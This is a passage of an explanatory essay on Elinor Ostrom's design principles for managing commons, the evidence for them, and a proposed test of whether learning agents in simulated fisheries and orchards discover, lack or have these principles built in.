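# Ostrom's design principles for the commons as a test of what learning agents discover

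## What did Ostrom find, and what is a learning agent in a commons?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources such as fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. She gathered cases of communities that had kept such a resource productive, some of them for centuries, without a government taking charge of it or anyone dividing it into private property. Many economists had expected resources managed this way to end in ruin. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that these communities had in common and called them design principles. In 2009 she shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on the commons.

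Computer scientists now build simulated fisheries and orchards where programs learn from experience how much to take. We can therefore ask whether the programs find anything like what the villagers found.

### The resource and the trap

In the book's second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, Ostrom defined a common-pool resource as one large enough that keeping people out is costly, though not impossible. What one person takes is also lost to the rest, as when one boat catches a fish that another could have caught. A weather forecast is also hard to keep from people, but reading it doesn't use it up.

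Ostrom distinguished a resource's stock from its flow. In a fishery, the fishing ground is the stock and the tons of fish landed are the flow. A renewable stock lasts as long as average withdrawal does not exceed average replenishment. Users face problems of appropriation (who takes how much, where and when) and provision (who does the work that keeps the resource going). These problems are connected, because farmers who think irrigation water is shared unfairly have little reason to help dredge the canal.

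The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version of the pessimistic prediction in 1968. Each herder on an open pasture keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so each adds animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin concluded that the solution had to come from outside the group. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, identified the assumption behind this kind of analysis, which is that resource users are "norm-free maximizers of immediate gains" who will not cooperate.

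Ostrom tested the prediction in the laboratory with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, and described the results in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Eight people each divided *e* tokens between a private investment with a fixed return *w* and a common pool. A player who put *x* tokens into the pool earned

*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) · *F*(*X*),

where *X* is the total that all eight put in and *F*(*X*) is the pool's output, which rises ever more slowly as *X* grows and eventually falls. An extra token enlarges the player's own share *x*/*X* and lowers the return on every token already in the pool, most of which belong to other people. The group earned most at a total of 36 tokens. Game theory predicted 64, eight from each player, and players who could not talk to one another did even worse than that. When the experimenters let them talk face to face, with no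 means of enforcing a promise, overuse fell and earnings rose. So the prediction describes isolated strangers fairly well, and people who can confer rather badly.

### How Ostrom reached the principles

Ostrom relied mostly on other people's fieldwork. Anthropologists, historians and engineers had written thousands of case studies, largely without reading work from outside their own disciplines. Her team screened more than 500 of them and coded 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems in a common format. She then looked for specific rules associated with success and found none. The team had recorded 27 different boundary rules and 112 harvesting rules, and the rules that worked at one site were absent at another.

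In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, eds., 2009), Ostrom recalled spending weeks on the cases and feeling like a dope for not seeing the pattern. She gave up on specific rules and asked more generally what the lasting institutions shared and the failed ones lacked. The lasting cases in her book ranged from more than 100 to more than 1,000 years old.

In 1990 Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and declined to say that any of them was necessary for success. She later cautioned against using them as blueprints. Other researchers have since tested them on many more cases. She also did not think that the irrigators and fishers had the principles in mind, any more than every good painter has studied the theory of painting. The principles are an observer's summary of many different sets of local rules. A program can likewise behave in a way that fits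 a principle without representing it.

### The eight principles

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, set up an association in 1483 to regulate its alpine pasture, forests and waste land. Under its articles an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture, and the existing inhabitants decided whom to admit. Without some such limit, people who hold back are saving grass for strangers.

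2. Fit with local conditions: limits on taking suit the place, and they match what people must contribute. At Alanya in Turkey about 100 fishers draw lots each September for named fishing sites, spaced so that one net does not block the fish bound for the next. Every day each boat moves one site east, and after January one site west, which gives everybody an equal chance at fish that migrate along the coast. The fishers needed more than a decade of trial and error to work this out. (The scheme dates only from the 1970s, so it illustrates the principle without belonging to the long-lived evidence for it.)

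3. Collective choice: most of the people who live under the everyday rules can take part in changing them. In Törbel all citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss rules and elect officials. One should read "most" loosely. In Alicante, one of Ostrom's Spanish irrigation cases, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare.

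4. Monitoring: those who watch are users themselves, or answer to the users. On the canals of Valencia, farmers take water in a fixed order, each as much as he needs, and a farmer who is not at his gate when the water arrives loses his turn. He therefore stands by his field and can easily watch the man ahead of him and the paid ditch-rider as well. Books of fines survive from the similar system at Castellón. From the fifteenth-century entries Ostrom estimated some 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water and about 200 recorded thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Guards surely missed some, but even four times that rate would be low.

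5. Graduated sanctions: the first penalty is small, and penalties rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. In three Japanese villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, most communities hired "detectives" to patrol the closed commons on horseback. A detective might settle an occasional offence for some cash and saké. Offenders also lost what they had cut, and paid the village to get their tools and horses back; at the far end of the scale stood ostracism and banishment. One detective came upon thirty intruders, heads of leading households among them, who were cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

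6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. Valencia's water court has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The heads of the canals question the parties in front of onlookers, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The head of the canal in dispute does not sit in judgment.

7. Recognition of the right to organise: outside authorities do not contest the users' right to make their own rules. The Alanya fishers deposit their signed list of sites with the mayor and the local gendarmes each year, and the officials leave enforcement to them. Things went otherwise in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, where governments nationalised forests that villages had managed. The states hired too few foresters to enforce their regulations, and some paid them so badly that bribes became ordinary income. Forests with limited access became forests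 open to anyone.

8. Nested levels: where the resource is part of a larger system, small units handle small matters inside larger ones. In the northern Philippines nine irrigation associations, known as *zanjeras*, share a brush dam a hundred metres long that the river destroys every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. A joint board decides when to rebuild it. Each association sends its own work teams and runs its own finances. Water goes roughly where the work came from: the three associations that supply 48% of the labour and materials receive 55% of the water.

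The fines were oddly small, given how Ostrom described the user's choice. Breaking a rule yields *B*, which is often more than the return *C* from keeping it, so a sanction *S* deters a selfish user who is sure of being caught only if *C* > *B* − *S*. Yet the guards at Castellón charged only a few pennies for water that could save a crop. Ostrom explained that many people keep a rule, even when breaking it would benefit them more, as long as they believe that most others keep it too. Monitoring gives them reason to believe this, and a small fine is a sign to the offender that the neighbours have noticed and, for now, still trust him. On this account, the principles work together, and a large fine from a stranger would be a poor substitute.

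### Rules about rules

Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, such as whose turn it is at the gate or how many cows may go up the mountain. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules, for instance through an annual meeting of cattle owners. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in that process and how it is set up, as with Alicante's land requirement for voters. Each level usually changes more slowly than the one below it, which lets people plan.

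Ostrom also counted a regularity in behaviour as a rule only if most of the people it affects know of it and expect others to watch for breaches and punish them. If farmers happen to draw water at different hours, that is a habit, and it becomes a rule once each of them knows that the others will object if he comes early.

The communities Ostrom studied moved between the levels. When the fishing went badly, the people who fished could also meet in the coffeehouse and change the rules they fished under. *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* describes people without that authority as "stuck in a single-tier world". They can't change the structure of the problem, so the best they can do is choose well within it. Hardin's herders are in this position, and so are the programs in most experiments.

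### What a learning agent is

A simulated commons is usually a Markov game, in which a set of agents choose from a set of actions at each step. The state describes the simulated world at one moment, and each agent receives part or all of it as an observation. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and everyone's actions, which is what "Markov" means. After each step, each agent receives a number called a reward.

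In an invented example, four agents share a pasture. The state is the amount of grass, which starts at 60 units and cannot exceed 100. Each round, each agent chooses how much to eat, and its reward is the amount it eats. If *R* units remain after grazing, the transition rule adds 0.4 · *R* · (1 − *R*/100) units of new growth. When each agent eats 2.5 units, 50 remain and 10 grow back, so the agents can continue this way forever. When each eats 5, the grass runs out in the fifth round, after each agent has eaten about 21 units in total. Agents that eat 2.5 each pass that total in the ninth round. But a single agent that switches from 2.5 to 5 gets its extra grass immediately, while the lost growth comes later and affects all four.

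Ostrom's own framework translates fairly easily into a Markov game. She explained in her Nobel lecture that she divided any "action situation" into seven parts, chosen to match the parts of a formal game, and assigned a type of rule to each.

| Part of an action situation | Rules that shape it | Counterpart in a Markov game |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Boundary rules | The set of agents |
| Positions | Position rules | Roles, if agents differ |
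| Actions | Choice rules | Each agent's set of actions |
| Information | Information rules | Observations and messages |
| Possible outcomes | Scope rules | States that play can reach |
| Control over outcomes | Aggregation rules | The transition rule |
| Costs and benefits | Payoff rules | The rewards |

In a village, the users may have helped fill in every row of the table, but in a simulation the experimenter normally fills in all of it before any agent acts. The agent then has only its policy to learn, which is the mapping from what it observes to what it does.

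Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. The agent tries to maximise the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are its successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In one standard method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*o*, *a*) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* after observation *o*. After each step it corrects the estimate:

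*Q*(*o*, *a*) ← *Q*(*o*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*o*, *a*)].

The bracket holds the reward just received, plus the best the agent now expects from its next observation *o*′, minus what it had expected before. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one in case it is better. In larger worlds a neural network stores the estimates, and other methods adjust the policy directly.

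The experimenter chooses the discount factor, γ, which can determine whether agents gain more from restraint or depletion. On the invented pasture, with γ at 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 25 units to each agent and rapid depletion about 18. With γ at 0.5, restraint is worth 5 and depletion about 9.5, so all four agents do better by stripping the pasture together. Ostrom saw the same difference among people. Local fishers who hope their grandchildren will fish the same water look further ahead than a trawler crew that can move down the coast.

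In independent reinforcement learning, each agent runs such a procedure alone and treats the others as part of its surroundings. This makes learning harder, because the surroundings change as the others learn, and it makes restraint hard to discover, because the other agents may eat whatever one agent leaves. The procedure doesn't include promises or a sense of shame unless the experimenter adds them. Apart from its longer horizon, an independent learner is about as close as anyone has come to building the norm-free maximiser that Ostrom objected to. The experimenter can also restart the pasture after every collapse, thousands of times if necessary, which no village could ever do.

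A language-model agent, by contrast, is built on a neural network that developers have trained on a very large body of text. The experimenter describes the commons in a written prompt and adds the record of past harvests and any messages from other agents. The model replies in text, which a program converts into an action. The network generally stays fixed during the experiment, so the agent adapts through its context, the growing record in its prompt, sometimes supplemented by stored notes. Such agents can bargain and make promises in ordinary language, which makes them more like the laboratory players who were allowed to talk. They also start with knowledge from their training. Hardin's parable and Ostrom's principles are widely discussed in print, so a model that proposes quotas and small fines in the first round may be recalling a solution rather than discovering one.

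### Why compare them

The comparison is meant to show which of the eight principles agents learn to follow when they could have done otherwise, and which they follow, or fail to follow, because of the simulation's design.

Swiss and Japanese mountain villagers developed very similar institutions without a common legislator or a textbook. Ostrom thought that long trial-and-error learning in harsh surroundings had led users who could easily change their own rules to "discover" underlying principles of good design. If the structure of the problem led them to these institutions, it might lead simulated learners to similar ones.

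The convergence is less clear than it looks, however. Ostrom considered it reasonable to assume that the Philippine associations drew partly on Spanish traditions, so Valencia and Luzon may not count as separate discoveries. She also chose cases that had lasted, and many communities that learn by trial and error do not last. Her villagers could also learn from more than their harvests, because they could talk, hold meetings, take a neighbour to court or elect somebody else. An agent that can only move and eat can learn when to stop eating, but it cannot learn to set a fishing calendar by vote.

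## How well does the evidence support the principles themselves?

A group of learning agents might run a simulated fishery for a million steps and never develop graduated sanctions. That matters only if graduated sanctions help keep a fishery going, rather than merely turning up in old villages.

Researchers have compared successful and failed commons in the field to learn which features are associated with success. They have also put people into artificial commons in the laboratory, where they can add a single feature and see what changes.

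### Comparing cases

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) assessed 91 studies published after 1990 that evaluated the principles, whether or not the studies mentioned them. All three reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom taught, and she commented on their manuscript, so the review was not independent of her. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score was used where they disagreed. The average was 3.73, slightly below "moderately supportive", and it varied little between forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems.

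The nine purely theoretical studies, out of 91, averaged 2.33, while the various kinds of empirical study averaged between 3.50 and 4.04, so the critics were mostly arguing from theory. The 31 studies that never mention the principles scored slightly higher than the 60 that do, mainly because all nine theoretical papers mention them. This suggests that the support doesn't come just from researchers finding the principles they set out to test.

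We can learn little about any particular principle from a general score, so Cox and colleagues also coded 77 cases, each a community or a few related communities managing a resource. For each case, they recorded whether the original author reported long-term success or clear failure, and whether the author's description showed each principle to be present or absent. They left a blank where the author gave no information or was ambiguous, and many cases have several blanks.

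They also found that the principles on boundaries, fit and monitoring each contain two claims, which they coded separately (1A and 1B, for example, in the table below). The two parts of fit, suiting rules to local conditions and matching benefits to contributions, can conflict. On the *acequias*, the community irrigation canals of New Mexico's Taos Valley, members normally get water in proportion to their land, and therefore to the work they owe. In a drought, they change the rule so that everybody gets enough to survive.

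The table shows how often each feature was present in successful and in failed cases, leaving out the blanks.

| Feature | Present in successes | Present in failures | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear user boundaries | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 0.31 |
| 2A. Limits suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 2B. Taking in proportion to contribution | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
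| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.47 |
| 4A. Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 0.59 |
| 4B. Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 0.79 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 0.43 |
| 7. Recognised right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.31 |
| 8. Nested levels | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.26 |

The last column is phi, a correlation for yes-or-no variables that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. If *a* successes have the feature and *b* lack it, while *c* failures have it and *d* lack it, then

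φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

For user boundaries, 31 × 22 − 2 × 8 is 666, and dividing by about 963 gives 0.69. (For the two halves of principle 2 the article prints 0.74 and 0.63, which don't match its own counts. The table has the values that do.)

The evidence for proportionality and accountable monitors stands out. Cox and colleagues illustrate accountable monitoring with two forests in Nepal that Gautam and Shivakoti studied. At Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them out of household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people at Dhulkhel were taking too much from the forest.

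At the other end of the table, 13 of 20 failed cases had nested levels and 13 of 20 had a recognised right to organise, so a community can evidently have either and still lose its forest.

For each row, Cox and colleagues calculated how likely such a lopsided result would be if the feature and success were unrelated. The probability was below 5% for every row except nested levels, at 6.5%. However, running eleven tests makes it more likely that at least one will fall below 5% by chance. A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by eleven, and five rows miss that lower threshold: resource boundaries, graduated sanctions, conflict resolution, the right to organise and nested levels.

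Missing data is a further problem. Proportionality has the highest correlation in the table, but only 22 of the 77 cases had enough information to count. The gaps also seem unlikely to be random. An author explaining a collapse has good reason to mention that the guards were useless, but may not mention the courts at all.

### Which combinations go with success

Ostrom thought that the principles work together, which a table with one row per principle cannot show. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries), with three coders per case. They also made the standard for success stricter by requiring that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users showed no signs of conflict or distrust. By this standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed.

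The successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, and the failures had 4.3. Communities with nearly all the features seldom failed. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven features succeeded, but their own table gives success rates of 86% in irrigation and 83% in forestry for cases with more than nine.

The team used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which features mattered. This method records whether each condition is present or absent in each case, then uses Boolean algebra to find the smallest sets of conditions that go with an outcome. Suppose that every surviving fishery in a sample had boundaries and either guards or a court, and that no failed fishery did. The method would return "boundaries and (guards or court)". Boundaries would then be necessary but not sufficient, and a fishery could do without guards if it had a court.

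The method needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Among those, most of the successful combinations included clear resource boundaries, proportionality, accountable monitors and conflict resolution. Each combination also included clear user boundaries and a varying set of four or five other features. Most failures lacked accountable monitors, graduated sanctions and both halves of principle 2.

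Twenty-seven cases are thin evidence for such specific results, because eleven yes-or-no features allow 2,048 combinations. Baggio and colleagues reran the analysis on all 69 cases, counting every blank first as "absent" and then as "present". The exact combinations depended on how they filled the blanks, and they warned against treating any of them as a general recipe. They were more confident that cases with more than eight features had much better odds of success, and that both halves of principle 2 were common in successes and rare in failures, whatever the resource.

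They ranked graduated sanctions directly after principle 2 in importance, whereas the earlier counts put them in the lower half. Both teams used much the same case studies, so the disagreement shows how much the rankings depend on the coding and the method. The evidence is weakest for fisheries, which is a problem for anyone who simulates one. Baggio and colleagues could tell whether penalties were graduated in only eight of the 20 fisheries, and they were graduated in four of those.

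Some of what a community needs also seems to depend on the resource it manages. Irrigators can easily watch each other, since a farmer at the tail end of a canal can look upstream to see why his field is dry. Tuna and the boats that chase them are much harder to watch, and Baggio and colleagues thought clear limits on who may fish mattered more for such mobile resources.

### Objections and replies

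Ostrom drew her principles mainly from institutions that had lasted, and finding a feature in survivors doesn't show that it helped them survive. The later reviews largely address this problem because they include many failures, such as 30 of the 63 cases in the user-boundaries row. But they still cover only commons that some scholar chose to write about, and a group that ruined its pasture in two years and dispersed probably left no case study.

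A harder problem is that correlation does not establish cause. Agrawal and Yadama, whose work Cox and colleagues cite, studied forest institutions in the Indian Himalaya and found that forests were in better condition where villagers hired a guard for more months. But Agrawal and Chhatre compared 95 community-managed forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition. Their explanation was that villagers hire guards when the forest is already in trouble. If so, the forest's poor condition leads to the hiring, and a simple count would make guards look harmful. Reverse causation can also make institutions look more helpful than they are, since a prosperous irrigation association can afford a court and a ditch-rider that a failing one cannot.

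A third factor may also explain both the institutions and their success. Singleton and Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this explains why they could adopt the principles at all. Harkes, who studied Indonesian fisheries, thought that trust, legitimacy and transparency were what really held the institutions together. Others pointed to factors outside the village. In a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India, Bardhan found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets. Cox and colleagues agreed that the list of principles is incomplete, but replied that this does not weaken the support they had found for those on it.

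I think one has to separate two questions here.

The features may predict well which commons are healthy, as the reply maintains, without causing their health. If trust produces both the careful guards and the thriving forest, a distrustful village won't gain much by hiring guards.

Other critics object to the wording. Young complained that the principles read as universal propositions, when different environmental problems call for different arrangements, and he preferred to diagnose the problem first. Several people found the idea of clear boundaries too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed. Cox and colleagues replied that a list of principles can be part of a diagnosis, and that even the critics of fixed boundaries don't want the land open to everyone. Their reply doesn't settle how fuzzy a boundary can become before the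 principle no longer holds. Baggio and colleagues found discrepancies between their coding and the earlier coding, and so called for better guidelines.

"Fit with local conditions" is probably the principle most vulnerable to hindsight, because after a fishery has collapsed, an observer can always conclude that its rules did not fit. All 20 successful cases in the table had rules that suited local conditions, but the same rules might have been described differently had the resource failed. Splitting the principles makes them somewhat easier to check. For future work, Cox and colleagues proposed a different division of monitoring, into watching the users and watching the resource, but the counts in the table do not follow that division.

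Scholars often called critical institutionalists object that the principles neglect power, custom and history. Frances Cleaver, for example, described villagers in Zimbabwe's Nkayi district who preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water rather than imposing sanctions. The village that apparently managed its water best also stood out for its other cooperative activities and cheerful social occasions. Critics also point out that a community can satisfy a principle on paper while a few powerful people make the decisions. Cox and colleagues answered that these critics do not deny that real participation helps. The cases in Cox and colleagues' own work support the distinction between form and practice. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had rules for graduated penalties, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well.

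This reply does not address who benefits. A pasture may stay green because the village has shut out its poorest herders, and a coder who looks only at the grass will record a success. Counting a case as a success only if there is no conflict helps a little, but people without power may keep quiet. Agrawal (2014), in *Studying the commons, governing common-pool resource outcomes*, argued that the field has to distinguish between different outcomes if its theory is to advance. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016), in *Design principles in commons science*, responded to a critique of their review by Araral. They corrected what they regarded as his factual errors but conceded two important points, that the relationships between the variables are complex and hard to unpack and that researchers had lumped diverse outcomes together. They thought both problems also affected Ostrom's own work and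 the wider field.

Finally, there are doubts about scale. Berkes asked whether a theory built on local cases could account for international markets, and Young thought it unlikely. In their 2010 review, Cox and colleagues had no data on large systems, though they found it plausible that proportionality, participation, conflict resolution and nested levels would still be useful there. Experiments have the opposite problem, because a laboratory group of five or eight people is much smaller than Törbel, with its 600 inhabitants, and may be able to do without institutions that a village needs.

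### What changes when people can talk and punish

In a laboratory, researchers can give some groups a means of punishment and withhold it from others, whereas they can't randomly assign courts to villages. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used experiments on the eight-player token game to challenge a common assumption in political theory, that without an outside enforcer people can't make credible promises they would gain by breaking.

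*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen 2010), which Ostrom co-wrote, summarises the findings of that line of experiments. Talking face to face helped even though players still made their choices anonymously. In another condition, players could pay a fee to fine someone else. This raised the group's earnings before fees and fines, but the fees and fines exceeded the gain. Punishment brought a net benefit once players could talk and also decide whether to have fines and how large the fines and fees should be.

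That last condition comes closest to Ostrom's villages, where people make the rules they live under. Some of the improvement must be due to communication, which helps even on its own. Still, the result supports collective choice in a way that case studies don't. Janssen, Lee and Tyson write that researchers have since replicated the effects of communication and costly sanctions in various other social dilemmas.

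In the token game, everyone makes one decision per round and the pool never changes. For the 2010 paper, Janssen's team built something much more like a simulated commons. Five people used the arrow keys to move figures around a 29-by-29 computer grid, and pressed the space bar to collect a token, worth two cents, from the cell they were on. Tokens grew back at a rate that depended on how many were left, so a stripped grid stayed empty.

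The grid started with 210 tokens, and each period lasted four minutes. A group that harvested everything at once would collect only slightly more than 210 tokens, worth about $4.20 in total. The best strategy was to keep the tokens at half density for most of the period and harvest everything just before the end. A group that did this could expect about 665 tokens, or $13.30.

The team tested communication, punishment, and the two combined. With communication, players could write to each other in a chat room before play. With punishment, they could pay one of their own tokens at any moment during play to take two from another player. Every group played three periods with its treatment's options and three without, and in half of the six treatments the periods without them came first. There were 33 groups, or 165 people, with five or six groups in each treatment.

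Groups that started without any tool emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so even faster in the second and third periods, so repetition alone did not teach them restraint. Once they could chat, they harvested more slowly and earned significantly more. A common plan was to leave the grid alone for an agreed time so that the tokens could multiply. Groups that had started with chat did not earn significantly less after losing it, which suggests that their understanding, or their agreement, lasted.

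When groups gained the ability to punish but not to chat, after three periods with neither, their gross earnings fell significantly. In the token game, fines had at least raised gross earnings. The tokens destroyed by punishing can't explain the fall, because gross earnings exclude them. They were also few, at roughly nine a period (about three punishments, each destroying three tokens). The players had not learned to leave more on the grid. In a survey afterwards, those who had been unable to chat gave fear of retaliation as an important reason for not punishing. Players retaliated 13% of the time when they could not chat, compared with 9% when they could.

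Combining chat with punishment brought the gains back, but they did not last as well as the gains from chat alone. After groups lost both tools, earnings fell in those that had used punishment. Janssen and his co-authors called this puzzling and suggested that punishing erodes the agreements people have made. But each treatment had only five or six groups, and the groups decided for themselves whether to punish, so it is also possible that those with the weakest agreements punished most.

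In *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen reviews ideas that help to explain such findings, including trust, reputation and conditional cooperation, which means holding back as long as others do. Talk may work on people because they already understand what a promise is. A reinforcement learner lacks that understanding, so adding a message channel to its environment does not give it what a chat room gave these players.

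### Which principles can serve as a test

Collective choice has the best causal support, at least in the limited form of people discussing a plan and deciding whether to have fines. Groups of strangers managed this within a few minutes. If agents that can talk and propose rules still deplete a commons when restraint would leave them better off, they have failed at something that works for people, and that failure needs explaining.

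Being able to punish did not help people who could not talk, and across all the conditions that allowed punishment, players left it unused in half of the periods. An agent that never learns to give up reward to punish others in silence has not shown a weakness, and may have learned the sensible thing. The case is more interesting when agents can also agree on what the punishment is for.

A human experiment is hardly needed to show that agents benefit from adjusting their harvest to the state of the resource. In a simulation, the experimenter knows how the resource grows and can calculate how much the agents lose by overusing it.

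Field studies strongly support user boundaries, proportionality and accountable monitors, and there are plausible mechanisms for all three, but the case studies cannot show that these features cause success. A simulation has an advantage over fieldwork here because the experimenter can fence off the pasture in half of the runs, or let agents elect their guards in some runs and impose guards in others. If a feature raises the yield in these tests, it makes sense to ask why the agents did not discover it themselves.

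The evidence is weakest for graduated sanctions (as opposed to sanctions in general), conflict resolution, outside recognition and nested levels. The two field reviews disagree about how much graduation matters, and every punishment in the grid experiment removed a fixed two tokens. None of these laboratory groups had a court, a government or a neighbouring group to deal with, so learning agents in an equally simple world should not be marked down if they do without such things.

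## How can one tell a learned principle from one that was built in?

Agents in a typical simulated fishery never call a meeting, because the program has no action for calling one. In some other simulations, agents vote every round because a programmer wrote an instruction that makes them vote. Neither case shows what agents would discover for themselves, so before comparing them with Ostrom's villagers, we have to work out what each simulation left for the agents to decide.

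### Four questions

The test below is this reference's own device. None of the researchers discussed here used it, although some of their experiments answer one or two of its questions. For each principle, one asks in this order:

1. Does the environment have an action, an observation or a state variable that could carry the principle? If it has none, the principle is inexpressible, and no amount of learning could have produced it.
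2. Did the designer fix it, in the environment, the rewards or the prompt? If so, it is built in.
3. Could the agents have done otherwise, and what did they do? If they had the means to follow the principle and did not, it is available but not learned.
4. Does the harvest suffer when the experimenter disables the behaviour? If it does, the principle is learned. If nothing changes, the likeness is probably an accident, and the principle counts as available but not learned.

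Imagine a pasture with four agents, each with its own quarter. If the experimenter fences each agent into its quarter, the boundary is built in. If there are no fences and the agents wander all over the pasture, they could have learned a boundary but did not. If there are no fences but the agents stay in their own quarters because each chases off intruders, the experimenter can take away their means of chasing. If the grass then runs out, the agents had learned a boundary.

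When Cox and colleagues coded field cases, they found that a principle often has several parts, and some can be built in while others are learned. For example, an experimenter may impose a quota but let the agents decide whether to respect it.

Turn-taking and matching procedures are easy to overlook as part of the design because they look like background. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, measured their effect by giving four buyers and four sellers, all language-model agents, the same private values, costs and instructions, and changing only the trading rules. In a call market, where traders submit sealed bids or asking prices and a program matches them, the agents realised 88.6% of the possible gains from trade. When they bargained in random pairs, they realised 56.4%. One model, Gemini, reached 100% in the call market but only 35.2% in a continuous double auction, where traders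 arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own. Someone who had seen only the call market would have credited Gemini's trading skill with a result that was mostly due to the matching program.

### The apple-harvesting game

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put independent reinforcement learners into a simulated orchard. The orchard is a good place to try the test because its rules are short and the article gives them almost in full.

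The orchard is a grid of squares, some with apples. Twelve agents share it, and each earns a reward by collecting apples. At each time step, an agent takes one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. It sees only a window that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. In that window, it appears blue and every other agent appears red.

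Whether a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the spot.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An agent that picks a patch down to one or two apples makes regrowth ten times slower. If an agent takes the last apple, nothing grows back in that patch until the game restarts, after 1,000 steps.

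The beam is five squares wide and removes any agent it hits from play for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses reward directly, but the target can't pick during those steps, and the shooter loses any time it spent chasing and aiming.

Each agent uses Q-learning, with a small neural network to store its estimates and a discount factor of 0.99. An apple 100 steps away is therefore worth about 0.37 of an apple now, so the agents still give considerable weight to future harvests. A single agent in a small orchard also learned to harvest sustainably. Impatience therefore can't fully explain whatever goes wrong in a group of twelve.

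The table applies the test to all eight principles.

| Principle | What the game offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Nobody can join or leave the twelve; the beam can keep others out of an area | Membership built in; territories learned in some versions |
| 2. Fit with local conditions | Agents see nearby apples and can leave them; there is no work to contribute | Restraint in shared areas available but not learned; proportionality inexpressible |
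| 3. Collective choice | No messages, no votes, no rule that agents could change | Inexpressible |
| 4. Monitoring | Each observation shows any agent in the window; nobody can appoint or dismiss a guard | Sight of neighbours built in; deliberate watching available but not shown to be learned; accountability inexpressible |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Every hit removes its target for 25 steps | Size of the penalty built in; graduation inexpressible |
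| 6. Conflict resolution | No judge and no way to appeal | Inexpressible |
| 7. Right to organise | No outside authority | Inexpressible |
| 8. Nested levels | One group and one orchard | Inexpressible |

Perolat and colleagues acknowledged most of these gaps. They wrote that people who manage a commons bargain, try to build consensus, think about each other's thoughts and ask local officials to arbitrate, and that the agents in their study can do none of this. They also studied only appropriation and left out provision. Proportionality therefore cannot appear, because the agents do no work that could determine how much they should take.

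The game has a penalty, but agents can't learn to graduate it by hitting repeat offenders more often than first offenders. The detectives in Ostrom's Japanese villages knew whom they had caught, whereas in this game all the other agents look the same shade of red. A policy also depends only on what the agent sees at the moment, so when an offender comes back after its 25 steps away, the others can't tell what it did.

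Deliberate watching is the least certain case. An agent could learn to turn towards a neighbour and check what it is taking, but the published measures (harvest, equality, sustainability and how often agents were out of the game) do not distinguish this from looking for apples.

The entry for restraint shows why agents must be able to violate a principle before anyone credits them with learning it. At the start of training, the agents moved at random, and the orchard stayed full because they hadn't yet learned to find apples. An observer might have mistaken this for restraint.

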